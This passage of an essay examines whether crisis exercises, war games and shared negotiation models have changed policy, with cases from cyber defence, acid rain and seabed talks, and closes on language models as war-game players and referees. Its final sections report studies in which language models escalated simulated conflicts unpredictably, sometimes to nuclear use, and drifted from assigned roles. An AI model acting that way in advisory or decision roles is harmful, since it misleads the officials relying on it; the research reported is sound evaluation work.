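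Openness makes conspiracy theories about an exercise easier to answer, though Event 201 shows that it doesn't prevent them. Anyone can look up the virus invented for that exercise and see that it was not the one that causes COVID-19. Organisers could also help by publishing, before the exercise, why they chose the scenario and which alternatives they rejected. Complete secrecy is worse, given what happened to Cygnus.

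### Eligible Receiver

In June 1997, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff tested the military's computer security with an exercise called Eligible Receiver. A few dozen specialists from the National Security Agency played a hostile state, using only tools that anyone could get online. Most of the defenders had no warning. Within days the attackers had broken into networks at the Pentagon and at the military's Pacific headquarters. They only simulated attacks on power and emergency phone systems.

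This made the result much harder to dismiss than a war game's. General LeMay could blame Sigma's umpires when his bombers failed in the game, but the Pentagon's passwords really were weak. The exercise still did not settle who should defend the networks. In February 1998, during a military build-up against Iraq, intruders got into more than a dozen military systems. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. Hamre, then deputy defence secretary, asked a room full of officials who was in charge of the response, and by several accounts nobody could tell him.

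The Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks that December, the first of several organisations that led to today's US Cyber Command. People involved usually credit both the exercise and the intrusion, which seems right. The exercise had shown senior officials how serious the weakness was, so they understood the intrusion quickly, but the task force came ten months after the intrusion and 18 months after the exercise. Hamre may have drawn a general lesson from this, since three years later he came up with the idea for Dark Winter.

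RAND had warned about the same danger in 1995 with The Day After in Cyberspace, an early exercise in the format it now uses for AGI. Officials and telecommunications executives faced a Persian Gulf crisis set in 2000, in which unexplained failures hit US phone networks, banks and transport. Players wanted someone in the White House to take responsibility for the problem. In 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on protecting critical infrastructure, with members from industry and government. However, the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 had already led to a review of the country's infrastructure vulnerabilities, so any effect of the exercise is hard to isolate.

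### GridEx and the value of repetition

The best example of an exercise that helped build a coalition is GridEx, a simulated cyber and physical attack on the North American power grid. The organisation that sets the electricity industry's reliability standards has run it every two years since 2011. Utilities and government agencies play from their own workplaces over two days, and senior executives and officials hold a separate discussion. Participation grew from about 75 organisations in 2011 to more than 500 in 2019.

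During the third GridEx, in November 2015, executives considered what would happen if an attack overwhelmed one company's computer specialists. Utilities had long sent each other repair crews after storms, but they had no equivalent for cyberattacks. A month later, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In January 2016 the industry's leaders set up a task force that created a mutual assistance programme, in which companies agree in advance how to lend each other experts and protect confidential information they share. Well over a hundred utilities have joined.

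This meets the definition of a coalition better than anything from Dark Winter or Cygnus, because separate companies made a specific commitment that has lasted a decade. The industry traces the programme to both the exercise and Ukraine, and the task force came so soon after both that it can't be attributed to either alone. Repetition probably helped. The organiser has permanent staff, many of the same people return, and a problem left unsolved in one round can embarrass them in the next.

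Attendance alone is weaker evidence of cooperation, and it fell by half between 2019 and 2023, to about 250 organisations. The programme also hasn't faced an attack on the scale of those in the exercises. Utilities had unusually good reasons to work together. A failure in one part of the grid can spread to its neighbours, most utilities don't compete for the same customers, and decades of dealing with storms had already built trust between them. AI companies compete fiercely and have no such habit of working together. They could still copy the smallest part of the arrangement, an agreement to lend security experts to a company under attack, which Hugging Face would have welcomed in July 2026.

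### The cases compared

The last column of the table rates the evidence that the exercise itself caused the action.

| Exercise | Problem found | Action taken | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Day After in Cyberspace, 1995 | No leader for defending civilian networks | Presidential commission, 1996 | Weak: a bombing had already prompted a review |
| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | Military networks easy to enter, nobody in charge | Joint task force, 1998 | Moderate: shared with a real intrusion |
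| Dark Winter, 2001 | Too little smallpox vaccine | Vaccine for the whole population | Weak to moderate: the attacks of 2001 explain most of it |
| GridEx, 2015 round | No plan for sharing cyber experts | Mutual assistance programme, 2016 | Fairly strong: shared with the attack in Ukraine |
| Alice, 2016 | No plan for quarantine | Little; key actions left undone | None for any improvement |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Hospitals and social care could not expand | Draft emergency law; 14 of 22 lessons incomplete in 2020 | Strong for the draft law |
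| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Unclear authority, no ready money, too few supplies | Order on flu vaccines; main gaps remained | Weak: rests on the White House's word |
| Event 201, 2019 | Poor cooperation between governments and companies | None known before COVID-19 | None |
| Munich, 2021 | No agreed triggers for early action | New biosecurity body, 2024; no triggers by 2022 | Weak: planning began before the exercise |
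| Pegasus, 2025 | Early findings on coordination and response plans | Revisions to a draft response plan | Strong for the revisions, weak for the wider strategy |

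## Have shared models and scenarios helped opponents reach agreement?

Governments that negotiate over pollution or mining rights often have a lot to lose, unlike the American utilities that promised to lend each other experts, and each side tends to bring its own figures. In talks about acid rain and about deep-seabed mining, opponents in each set of talks shared a computer model instead. In South Africa, people from rival camps worked together to write a set of stories about their country's future. Of these efforts, the acid rain model is the most likely to have shaped an agreement that took effect, though it probably influenced how governments divided the work more than whether they did it.

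### Acid rain

Sulphur dioxide from a power station can fall as acid rain in another country. Europe's prevailing wind blows from the south-west, so the north and east received a lot of pollution from other countries, and by the 1980s fish had disappeared from thousands of lakes. In 1985 European governments agreed that each would cut its sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. According to *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007), they were planning to follow this with a flat cut of 60 per cent.

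Hordijk and Amann both led work on RAINS, a model that the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, began to build in 1983. It has four main parts:

1. **Emissions.** The model estimates each country's sulphur emissions from its energy use and industry.
2. **Transport.** It calculates how much of that sulphur the wind carries to each part of Europe.
3. **Damage.** It compares the result with the "critical load", the amount of acid that an ecosystem can absorb every year without long-term harm. Soil formed from limestone neutralises acid well, while soil formed from granite does not.
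4. **Cost.** It estimates what each country would pay for further cuts.

Officials could ask what their current policies would lead to over the next 40 years. They could also set a target and ask for the cheapest way to reach it. In simplified form, the model then looks for the emissions *E* of each country *i* that minimise the total cost of the cuts,

Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ), subject to Σᵢ *t*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢ ≤ *L*ⱼ for every place *j*

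Here *C*ᵢ is country *i*'s cost of cutting its emissions to that level, *t*ᵢⱼ is the share of its sulphur that lands on place *j*, and *L*ⱼ is the most sulphur place *j* should receive.

An invented example shows why this is better than a flat cut. Countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. A lake district in B receives 40 per cent of A's sulphur and 20 per cent of B's, a total of 60 units, but can tolerate only 42. If both countries cut emissions by 30 per cent, the total falls to 42. If removing a unit costs 1 million euros in A and 2 million in B, which has already made its cheapest cuts, the flat cut costs 90 million. A could protect the lakes equally well by cutting 45 units alone (0.4 × 45 = 18), for 45 million.

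Agreeing on who should pay is harder than calculating the savings with a model, because B now saves 60 million while A pays 15 million more than before to protect B's lakes. A flat cut at least looks fair, and Hordijk and Amann say that negotiators accepted targeted cuts only slowly, after seeing many sample calculations.

In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load fell from 30 per cent in 1990 to 7 per cent. With minor changes, this scenario became the basis of the sulphur protocol that governments signed in Oslo in 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimated the saving at several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts.

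Governments had good reasons to trust RAINS. Twelve countries from East and West had founded IIASA in 1972, partly to ease Cold War tensions. Raiffa, in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, recalls the founders' concern that the institute's work should never benefit one nation over another. The modellers came from many countries and went through the input data with each government separately. A minister whose own officials have checked the national figures cannot easily dismiss the result as foreign propaganda. Officials could also learn to use the model in a few hours and explore awkward questions with it without a modeller present.

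Most of the praise for RAINS comes from its makers. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that governments could not have negotiated their next agreement, which covered four pollutants, without a model of this kind. That is possible, but *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that they had agreed on the 1985 cut, and on a convention to protect the ozone layer, without one. The protocol also doesn't account for the whole fall in European sulphur emissions, which exceeded 60 per cent in 20 years. By Hordijk and Amann's own figures, part of the reduction came from changes in energy sources. Europe would very likely have cut its sulphur anyway, but RAINS helped it to do so more cheaply and in places where the cuts did more good.

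### A price for mining the seabed

In the 1970s, the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea had to decide what companies should pay to mine metal-rich nodules on the ocean floor, outside any country's waters. India, speaking for developing countries, wanted an upfront fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted no upfront fee. Both sides changed their positions after reviewing a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, which summarises the episode from the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*.

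The MIT model estimated the costs and revenues of a mining project over its whole life, so delegates could test a set of payments and see what the company would have left. The timing of a payment mattered as much as its size. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a company needs a return of 15 per cent a year and earns nothing from a site for seven years. Paying $60 million at the start is then equivalent, for the company, to paying 60 × 1.15⁷ ≈ $160 million in year seven. For the international authority that collects the money, if it can borrow at 5 per cent, the same fee is equivalent to only 60 × 1.05⁷ ≈ $84 million in year seven. Both sides would therefore prefer a year-seven payment between those two figures to the original fee. India learned that a large early fee could stop anyone from mining, and the Americans learned that companies could afford to pay something.

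Developing countries had reason to distrust this model because it came from an American university and the main report on it appeared under Sea Grant, a US government programme. But the modellers had published their work, and delegates could question them at informal seminars that Quaker and Methodist groups arranged. The results were also inconvenient for both sides, which suggested that the model was not American propaganda.

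Sebenius (1981), in *The computer as mediator*, adds that a seemingly independent model can protect negotiators' pride, because it lets them be "convinced" to leave an entrenched position without conceding anything to their opponents. This helps diplomats who have to explain the change at home. Sebenius worked on the seabed negotiations himself, so he saw this firsthand but was not a neutral observer.

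Samarasan (1990) writes in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design* that all parties should ideally accept the use of a model, understand it at some level, and feel that they own the process. The delegates had not built the MIT model, so they met the third condition only partly, by questioning its makers and testing their own proposals on it. Samarasan also warns against leaving the modelling to technical experts, who have interests of their own, and against each side bringing a rival model. Something like the rival-model problem has since arisen at the International Seabed Authority, which now regulates this kind of mining. It hired MIT's Materials Systems Laboratory to compare ways of charging miners (*Development of an Economic Model*, 2022), but other groups had models too. The Authority published a comparison of four models because they were supposedly similar but gave different results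 (International Seabed Authority, 2022). Working out which assumptions caused the differences is useful, but it settles an argument much more slowly than having one model that everybody trusts.

The compromise on fees did not last. On 30 April 1982 the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against the treaty, while 130 countries voted for it and 17 abstained (Heritage Foundation, *The Law of the Sea Treaty*, 1982). Some American opponents objected to paying any fee. Senator Russell Long complained in 1979 that Americans would have to pay an international organisation for rights they already had at no cost. A better estimate of mining profits could not resolve that objection, and Sebenius accepts that models may be irrelevant when basic values clash. The United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) later set aside the detailed payment terms. The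 Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Seabed Mining and the Fracturing of Ocean Governance* still calls commercial mining speculative, so nobody has been able to check the 1970s estimates against a working mine.

*The seabed and the South* (Ranganathan, 2023) argues that the usual story of how the seabed rules emerged erases the radical alternatives that some diplomats from developing countries proposed. In that story, sensible moderates prevail over "extremists" such as the Cameroonian diplomat Paul Bamela Engo. The argument concerns the negotiations as a whole, but it applies well to the model. A model of company profits helps delegates decide how much companies should pay, but not whether private companies should be mining the seabed at all. It may make opposition to private mining look unserious, because the model has no input for that position.

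### Four futures for South Africa

In 1991, as South Africa's white government and its opponents were starting to negotiate an end to apartheid, Pieter le Roux and Vincent Maphai of the University of the Western Cape wanted to write scenarios for the country. They first thought of these as the opposition's answer to the establishment's scenarios, according to a book extract on AbeBooks by their facilitator, Adam Kahane. But they assembled a more mixed team of 22, which Reos Partners says included officials, academics, trade unionists and business people. Among them were Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni of the African National Congress (ANC) and the retail magnate Christo Wiese. Kahane came from the oil company Shell, which supported the project together with a German foundation, the Daily Maverick reports.

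The team held three workshops of three days each at Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town. It agreed on four plausible futures for the years 1992 to 2002, which Deeper News (2019) sets out:

- **Ostrich:** the white government refuses to face reality, and there is no negotiated settlement.
- **Lame Duck:** there is a settlement, but the transition is slow and the government is too weak to decide anything.
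- **Icarus:** a popular new government takes over quickly, spends far more than it can afford and crashes the economy.
- **Flight of the Flamingos:** the transition succeeds, and everyone rises slowly and together.

The newspaper now called the Mail & Guardian published the stories in July 1992. Their admirers believe that the ANC learned from them, and from Icarus in particular, to be careful with public money. Manuel became finance minister in 1996 and kept deficits low, and Mboweni later ran the central bank. Years afterwards, Manuel told Kahane that Mont Fleur had not led directly to this policy, but that a fair amount of the policy could be traced back to it.

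This is weak evidence, for much the same reason as the Berlin players' memories of their game. The ANC had other reasons to be careful, since it inherited large debts and the currency fell sharply in 1996. It had also heard similar arguments elsewhere. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes several other projects of the time. Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, had promoted a "High Road" and a "Low Road" for the country since 1986 and presented them to ANC leaders before the settlement. Stronger evidence would be a memo from a budget dispute that cited Icarus, just as George Ball's memo cited Sigma.

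The scenarios also had little research or quantification behind them, as the training site Mind Tools notes. The ANC's left wing and business disagreed centrally about whether heavy public spending would wreck the economy, and how much was too much. Icarus was built on the assumption that the spending would be ruinous. Critics on the left, such as Patrick Bond, saw exercises like this as a way for business to talk the ANC out of redistribution. The exercises may have had that effect even if nobody intended it. People accept a warning about overspending more easily from a story they helped to write than from a mining company, whether or not the warning is right.

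### World Climate

World Climate combines a role-play with a climate model called C-ROADS. Players represent countries or blocs at UN climate talks and pledge when their emissions will peak and how fast they will then fall. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, which runs in seconds and shows everyone how warm the planet would be in 2100. The first round of pledges usually falls well short of the goal, so the players negotiate again. World Climate improves on many military war games by using published equations, instead of a facilitator's opinion, to determine the results of players' decisions.

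Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed more than 2,000 participants before and after 39 role-play sessions in eight countries. On average, participants gained knowledge about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and became more inclined to learn more and take action. The gains were just as strong among Americans who oppose government regulation of markets, which is encouraging for efforts to reach across political divides. Participants whose sense of urgency grew also tended to become more willing to act, but the study found no such link with gains in knowledge.

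The study had no comparison group, and it measured people's intentions rather than their actions. It also provides little evidence about agreement between real opponents, because a student playing India can easily give up coal when no miners will lose their jobs. American climate negotiators have found C-ROADS useful for adding up other countries' pledges, but that doesn't show that the model has changed any government's offer.

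### Could AI have a model like this?

Acid rain suited a shared model unusually well. A model of AI risk with the same four parts would run into trouble in most of them:

| Part of the model | Acid rain | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Tonnes of sulphur, which follow from fuel use | Computing power is countable, but dangerous abilities are much harder to measure |
| Transport | Wind and chemistry | Theft, copying and misuse, which depend on what people decide to do |
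| Damage threshold | Critical loads, from soil science | None agreed |
| Cost of cuts | Known prices for cleaner fuel and filters | Lost sales and lost advantage over rivals, which companies keep secret |

The third row shows the most serious problem. Negotiators in the 1990s could argue about whether to protect 93 or 95 per cent of ecosystems because they broadly agreed on how acid damages lakes. Well-informed forecasters have given estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Setting a damage threshold in a model of AI risk would mean siding with some of these forecasters, and those who disagreed would reject the model.

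However, successful models have often been partial. The first version of RAINS covered only sulphur, and the MIT model left out almost everything except money. A partial model for AI could cover computing power and avoid the question of how dangerous AI is. Suppose several companies are considering a promise to stop training larger models for 90 days after a serious warning sign, and they worry about a rival that refuses to join. If the rival has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40 per cent of the time, it can carry out

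100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

during the pause. The companies can compare this with what they have already used themselves and see whether 90 days would cost them their lead or only a small part of it. They may dispute the number of chips or how busy they are, but inspectors, customs records and electricity bills can narrow disagreements of that kind. A sceptic about AI risk can accept the calculation as readily as a pessimist.

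Such a model would go out of date quickly, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, whereas a lake's critical load changes slowly. If the computing needed halved every year, a limit on computing power would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after three years to keep the same abilities out of reach. The parties would therefore have to agree on both the limit and a procedure for revising it. They would also be measuring only what is easy to count, so a government could come to believe that a company with few chips is safe.

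Finding an owner for the model that all sides trust may be the hardest part. AI companies have the best data and the most to gain from a favourable result, while much of the independent research on AI risk depends on donors who are already worried about it. IIASA's example suggests that companies, their critics and more than one government, ideally including the United States and China, could pay for the model jointly. The model's staff could check each company's confidential figures and publish only totals.

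The timing of a shared model would still matter. European governments had already signed a treaty on air pollution and agreed to a crude flat cut in emissions before they let the RAINS model guide their next agreement, 11 years after IIASA began building it. The seabed model helped while both sides wanted a treaty, but it could not save the treaty when the new American government rejected the terms. Governments and AI companies that want a shared model would therefore do well to start with a simple promise that needs no model, such as reporting how much computing power each uses. Those reports would also supply data for a better agreement later.

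## What can make an exercise mislead its participants?

Many of a war game's assumptions exist only in the facilitator's head, so players can rarely check them before relying on the game, as officials could with the figures in the acid rain model. Players may also trust a game's conclusions more than a report's, because they feel they reached them on their own. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) quotes a working group of American military analysts who described the opposite of a valid game as one that "appears valid and deceives the ...".

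### Rulings that decide the lesson

A game's results reflect the assumptions built into its rules and the judgments of its facilitators. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired that working group, argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player rather than a neutral controller, because whoever decides what each move achieves controls the world the others play in. Even small biases in these decisions can compound. Suppose a treaty holds only if three inspections succeed. A neutral expert would give each inspection a 50 per cent chance, but a facilitator who distrusts treaties gives it 30 per cent. The chance that all three succeed drops from 12.5 per cent (0.5³) to 2.7 per cent (0.3³), though no single ruling looks unreasonable.

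An adjudicator can be right about the odds and still remove the most useful event in a game, as happened when the Japanese navy gamed its attack on Midway in May 1942. The umpire rolled dice and ruled that American land-based bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, the Akagi and the Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the presiding officer, cut the hits to three, which saved the Akagi, and the Kaga later returned to the game too. A month later American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers. The story comes largely from a book by two Japanese officers, one of whom was the umpire. Ugaki's ruling was defensible, although people usually tell the story as a warning he ignored. In the real battle, bombers based on Midway hit none of the carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. His mistake was to stop the players from finding out what the fleet would do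 without two of its carriers.

The risk is greater when the same people design a game, adjudicate it and write up the results, as happened with Intelligence Rising. If they believe that treaties fail, for example, that belief can affect the scenario, the rulings and the choice of which moments to describe, and the paper will then seem to confirm it.

Organisers can reduce this risk by having the group set the odds instead of one person. In a method that the game designer Tom Mouat recommends, everyone privately writes down a probability for a disputed action, they all reveal their numbers together, and the median is used. The organisers also record how far apart the numbers were. That record isn't enough, because when Epstein tried a version with four AI judges, the spread of their estimates did not show which rulings were fragile. Organisers should therefore also state how many rulings each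 conclusion depends on. Epstein's test case was an exercise about the Hugging Face breach, from which his own organisation, the Long Game Project, had published four findings, including one that depended on only 15 rulings.

### Millennium Challenge

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a three-week exercise to test new ideas for fighting a fast, networked war. It cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with thousands of real troops. General William Kernan, who led the command, promised beforehand that the team playing the enemy would be free to win.

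Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, a country in the Persian Gulf. He expected the Americans to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When the American fleet approached with an ultimatum, he struck first, using missiles and small boats to sink an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships. The organisers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. According to Van Riper, they then told him to switch on air-defence radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and forbade him to shoot down aircraft bringing in troops. When he found that the controllers were also overriding his orders, he gave up command of his team. He complained that the exercise was scripted and that the command would present its ideas as proven anyway.

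The command replied that the real troops were available only briefly, and that ending the exercise after the first attack would have wasted them. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked whether it was better to kill him on the first day and leave him idle for the next 13, or to revive him and keep experimenting. Kernan's deputy denied that anybody had fixed the result. Defenders of the exercise add that the simulation had placed the fleet unrealistically close to the shore. But the command acknowledged in its own report, which became public years later, that the limits on the enemy had eventually made the outcome scripted.

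Pace was right about refloating the ships, because troops can't practise a landing if the enemy has sunk their transport. The later restrictions are much harder to defend, because an exercise can't test whether a landing would succeed if the enemy is forbidden to stop it. The command used one event both to train troops and to test ideas, and when the two purposes conflicted, it protected the training but still wanted the test results.

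Before a game, the sponsor and organisers could agree in writing who may change the rules and for what reasons. The organisers would log every change, and the leader of the opposing team would write a chapter of the report that the sponsor cannot edit. Suppose an AI company pays for a game in which ministers try to shut down its model. If they succeed on the first turn, the organisers may have a good reason to switch the model back on so that everyone can keep playing, but they have to report that the ministers succeeded.

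### Players who already agree

When most players share a concern before they arrive, their agreement at the end is weak evidence of what outsiders would accept. Refusals can produce this problem even if the organisers invite a balanced group. Suppose they invite 20 people who are worried about AI and 20 sceptics, and 16 of the worried and four of the sceptics come. If all the worried players and one sceptic support a proposal, the organisers can report that 85 per cent of players backed it. If the people in each group who stayed away were split in the same way as those who came, support among everyone invited would be only 62.5 per cent.

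Discussion among like-minded people can move them further from everyone else. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together small groups of residents from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, in Colorado, to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, even in anonymous answers, the Boulder residents were more liberal, the Colorado Springs residents were more conservative, and members of each group agreed with each other more. An organiser watching only the Boulder groups would have seen people reach a consensus on the climate treaty, and might have missed that the treaty's opponents were moving away from it.

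A game can strengthen a small coalition while making a large one harder to build. Adding one sceptic to a table of 12 does little to prevent this, because that person has to argue with everybody or keep quiet. Organisers would probably do better to show the recommendations, without the story that led to them, to people who did not play but would have to accept them, such as an AI company's lawyer or an opposition politician. If they reject a recommendation that every player supported, their reasons will be more useful to the organisers than more praise. The report on the game should also say who declined to attend.

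### Six likely steps

Suppose a scenario has six steps: a company builds a much stronger model, a foreign state steals it, somebody removes its safeguards, a criminal group gets a copy, the group attacks a power grid, and the operator cannot restore electricity for a week. Even if each step has a 70 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario is unlikely, with a chance of 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent.

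People tend to judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because an invasion is only one possible route to a suspension. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent, more than three times the first group's 0.14 per cent. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

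Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others Gerald Ford, and each group then rated its imagined winner as more likely to win. The effect can extend to what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that homeowners who had imagined using cable television were more than twice as likely to subscribe later as those who had only heard about its benefits. War-game players spend hours imagining a scenario and acting inside it, so the effect on them may be larger, though neither experiment involved a game.

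Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, but the effect can reverse when the event is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, afterwards rated their own chance of catching it lower than students who had only read about it did. A game may therefore lead players to overestimate the risk of a blackout but worry less about a gradual change, such as officials leaving more decisions to AI.

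Dismissing a danger because one story about it is unlikely would be a mistake. If a week-long blackout could happen in five independent ways, each with a 12 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47 per cent. Organisers should therefore ask players about the blackout, not the story, and have them list other ways it could happen and reasons why it might not. Asking for a count instead of a percentage can also help. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65 per cent of people judged a combination of two conditions more common than one of those conditions alone when they estimated percentages, but only 25 per cent did when they estimated how many people out of 100. A facilitator could ask, "In how many of 100 futures like ours does the power stay off for a week?"

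### Does a race game teach players to race?

Many games about AI begin with the United States and China racing to build it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) worried in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could itself make cooperation harder and encourage states to neglect safety. A game could do this more effectively than a speech, because its players practise racing and receive points for it.

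Even the name of a game can affect how people play. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had Stanford students play a standard two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. About two-thirds cooperated when the experimenter called it the Community Game, and about a third when he called it the Wall Street Game, although the payoffs were the same. Other students had nominated the players as especially likely or unlikely to cooperate, but these nominations barely predicted who did.

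Designers of race games can reply that players learn the value of agreements by seeing what happens without them. A game that left out the rivalry would give ministers a false picture of how easy cooperation is. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to value such agreements over many games, but most players attend only one, and it will probably turn into a race. Players can also discover a need for agreements in a game without a race, as European officials did when they faced criminals in the exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe.

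An experiment could help settle this. Organisers would randomly assign groups to two versions of a game with the same countries, technology and dice. In one, the briefing describes a race and only one team can win. In the other, the briefing is neutral and both sides can win together. A month later, researchers would ask the players how likely they think a real race is, and whether they would give up some of their country's lead for an agreement with inspections. The designers would be right if players of the race version were more willing to give up some of that lead, and the critics would be right if those players mainly wanted to go faster.

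Exercises can be run as randomised trials even with busy professionals. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the think tank CSIS ran crisis games this way in early 2023, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. It varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI and found no observable effect on their strategy. So experienced players do not respond to every change in a scenario, and a race frame may affect ministers less than a name affects students. Until somebody tests this, designers should at least include a way for everyone to win.

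### Language models as players

A trial like this needs many games, and few ministers have time for them. Language models can play as many as needed. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that works with American intelligence agencies, have used a system called Snow Globe that can play allies or enemies, invent new events in response to players' moves, and run whole games without people. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which six people worked with AI assistants. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested an option they had not considered, though perhaps only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. This is a sensible use of a model because people can judge its suggestions for themselves.

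Letting a model play a government and treating its decisions as evidence is riskier. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now obsolete. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated nuclear crisis games.

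Other models have been much more restrained. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) put two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute into a crisis and let the AI players set their own goals. The states avoided war, and avoided it again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

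In November 2025, fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior officers played against an AI version of Russia in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the AI, an older ChatGPT model, never made a direct nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it too logical and measured, and at one point it proposed a UN environmental conference that served no obvious Russian purpose. Although it imitated the Kremlin poorly, it was a useful opponent. It invented a legal justification for the platform that had the attachés arguing over how to respond, and its answer to another NATO move split them between assertiveness and restraint.

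The set-up may explain much of the difference. The AI Russia's caution is not surprising, because its instructions included a penalty for escalation. Payne's players had specified goals and a menu of moves, while League and Dawson's players had no set goals at first and could do anything. In *War on the Rocks*, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offered another explanation, which is that models learn from texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson admit they can't tell which explanation is right after only a few runs of each version. The language of the instructions also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that models playing a board game with fictional countries gave more aggressive recommendations in English than in some other languages.

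Comparisons with people give little reason to substitute models for human players. Payne summarises an earlier comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crises. The models' choices were similar to people's at first but diverged in later rounds. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, and reasoned little about an adversary. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions would not capture how weird people are.

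Running more games can't correct this. If a model uses nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of 1,000 games, the margin of error is only about 1.4 percentage points, but the figure describes only that model under those instructions. If real leaders would use them in 5 per cent of such crises, another million games would shrink the margin of error without bringing the estimate any closer to 5 per cent. Panda and Reddie consider games played entirely by models a category error, because war games exist to study how people think. Such games are still useful for studying the models, and governments will need to know how an AI adviser behaves under pressure before they rely on one.

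### Language models as referees

An AI referee is also cheap to rerun, so organisers can check whether it makes the same rulings. Epstein did this with 378 player actions from nine games of the Hugging Face exercise. He kept the actions and dice rolls the same and varied only how the referee set the target that a roll had to reach. Rerunning the same AI referee changed 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes when it could choose the target freely, and 3 to 6 per cent when it could only adjust a number from a rulebook. The games averaged 42 actions each, so a rerun would change about six outcomes per game without the rulebook and about two with it.

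The choice of model mattered less than how much freedom the judge had. Replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a share of outcomes about three percentage points higher than a rerun did, and nine games were too few to confirm this difference. Organisers should therefore decide how much freedom to give a judge before they choose a model.

Overall success rates can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only eight, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. If one of those reversals decided whether a model was stolen or a treaty was signed, the players would have learned a different lesson.

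Epstein measured consistency rather than accuracy, and a rulebook can give the same wrong result every time. His comparison included no human umpires, who may be no more consistent than the AI referee. Organisers can at least measure its inconsistency. They could restrict the AI referee to a rulebook, log its reasons, rerun it and publish how many outcomes changed.

### A safety case before anyone acts

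*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no war game using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An earlier review of such games, *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), made safety recommendations, but this demand was not its central claim.

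Matlin names five ways in which these games can fail, which mean roughly the following:

- **Decision laundering.** Officials present a choice as the result of a game when it came from a model or from themselves.
- **Adjudication opacity.** Nobody can tell why a move succeeded or failed.
- **Role collapse.** Models stop behaving like the different characters they are playing. A small model in early tests of Snow Globe, for example, often favoured diplomacy even when its assigned character did not.
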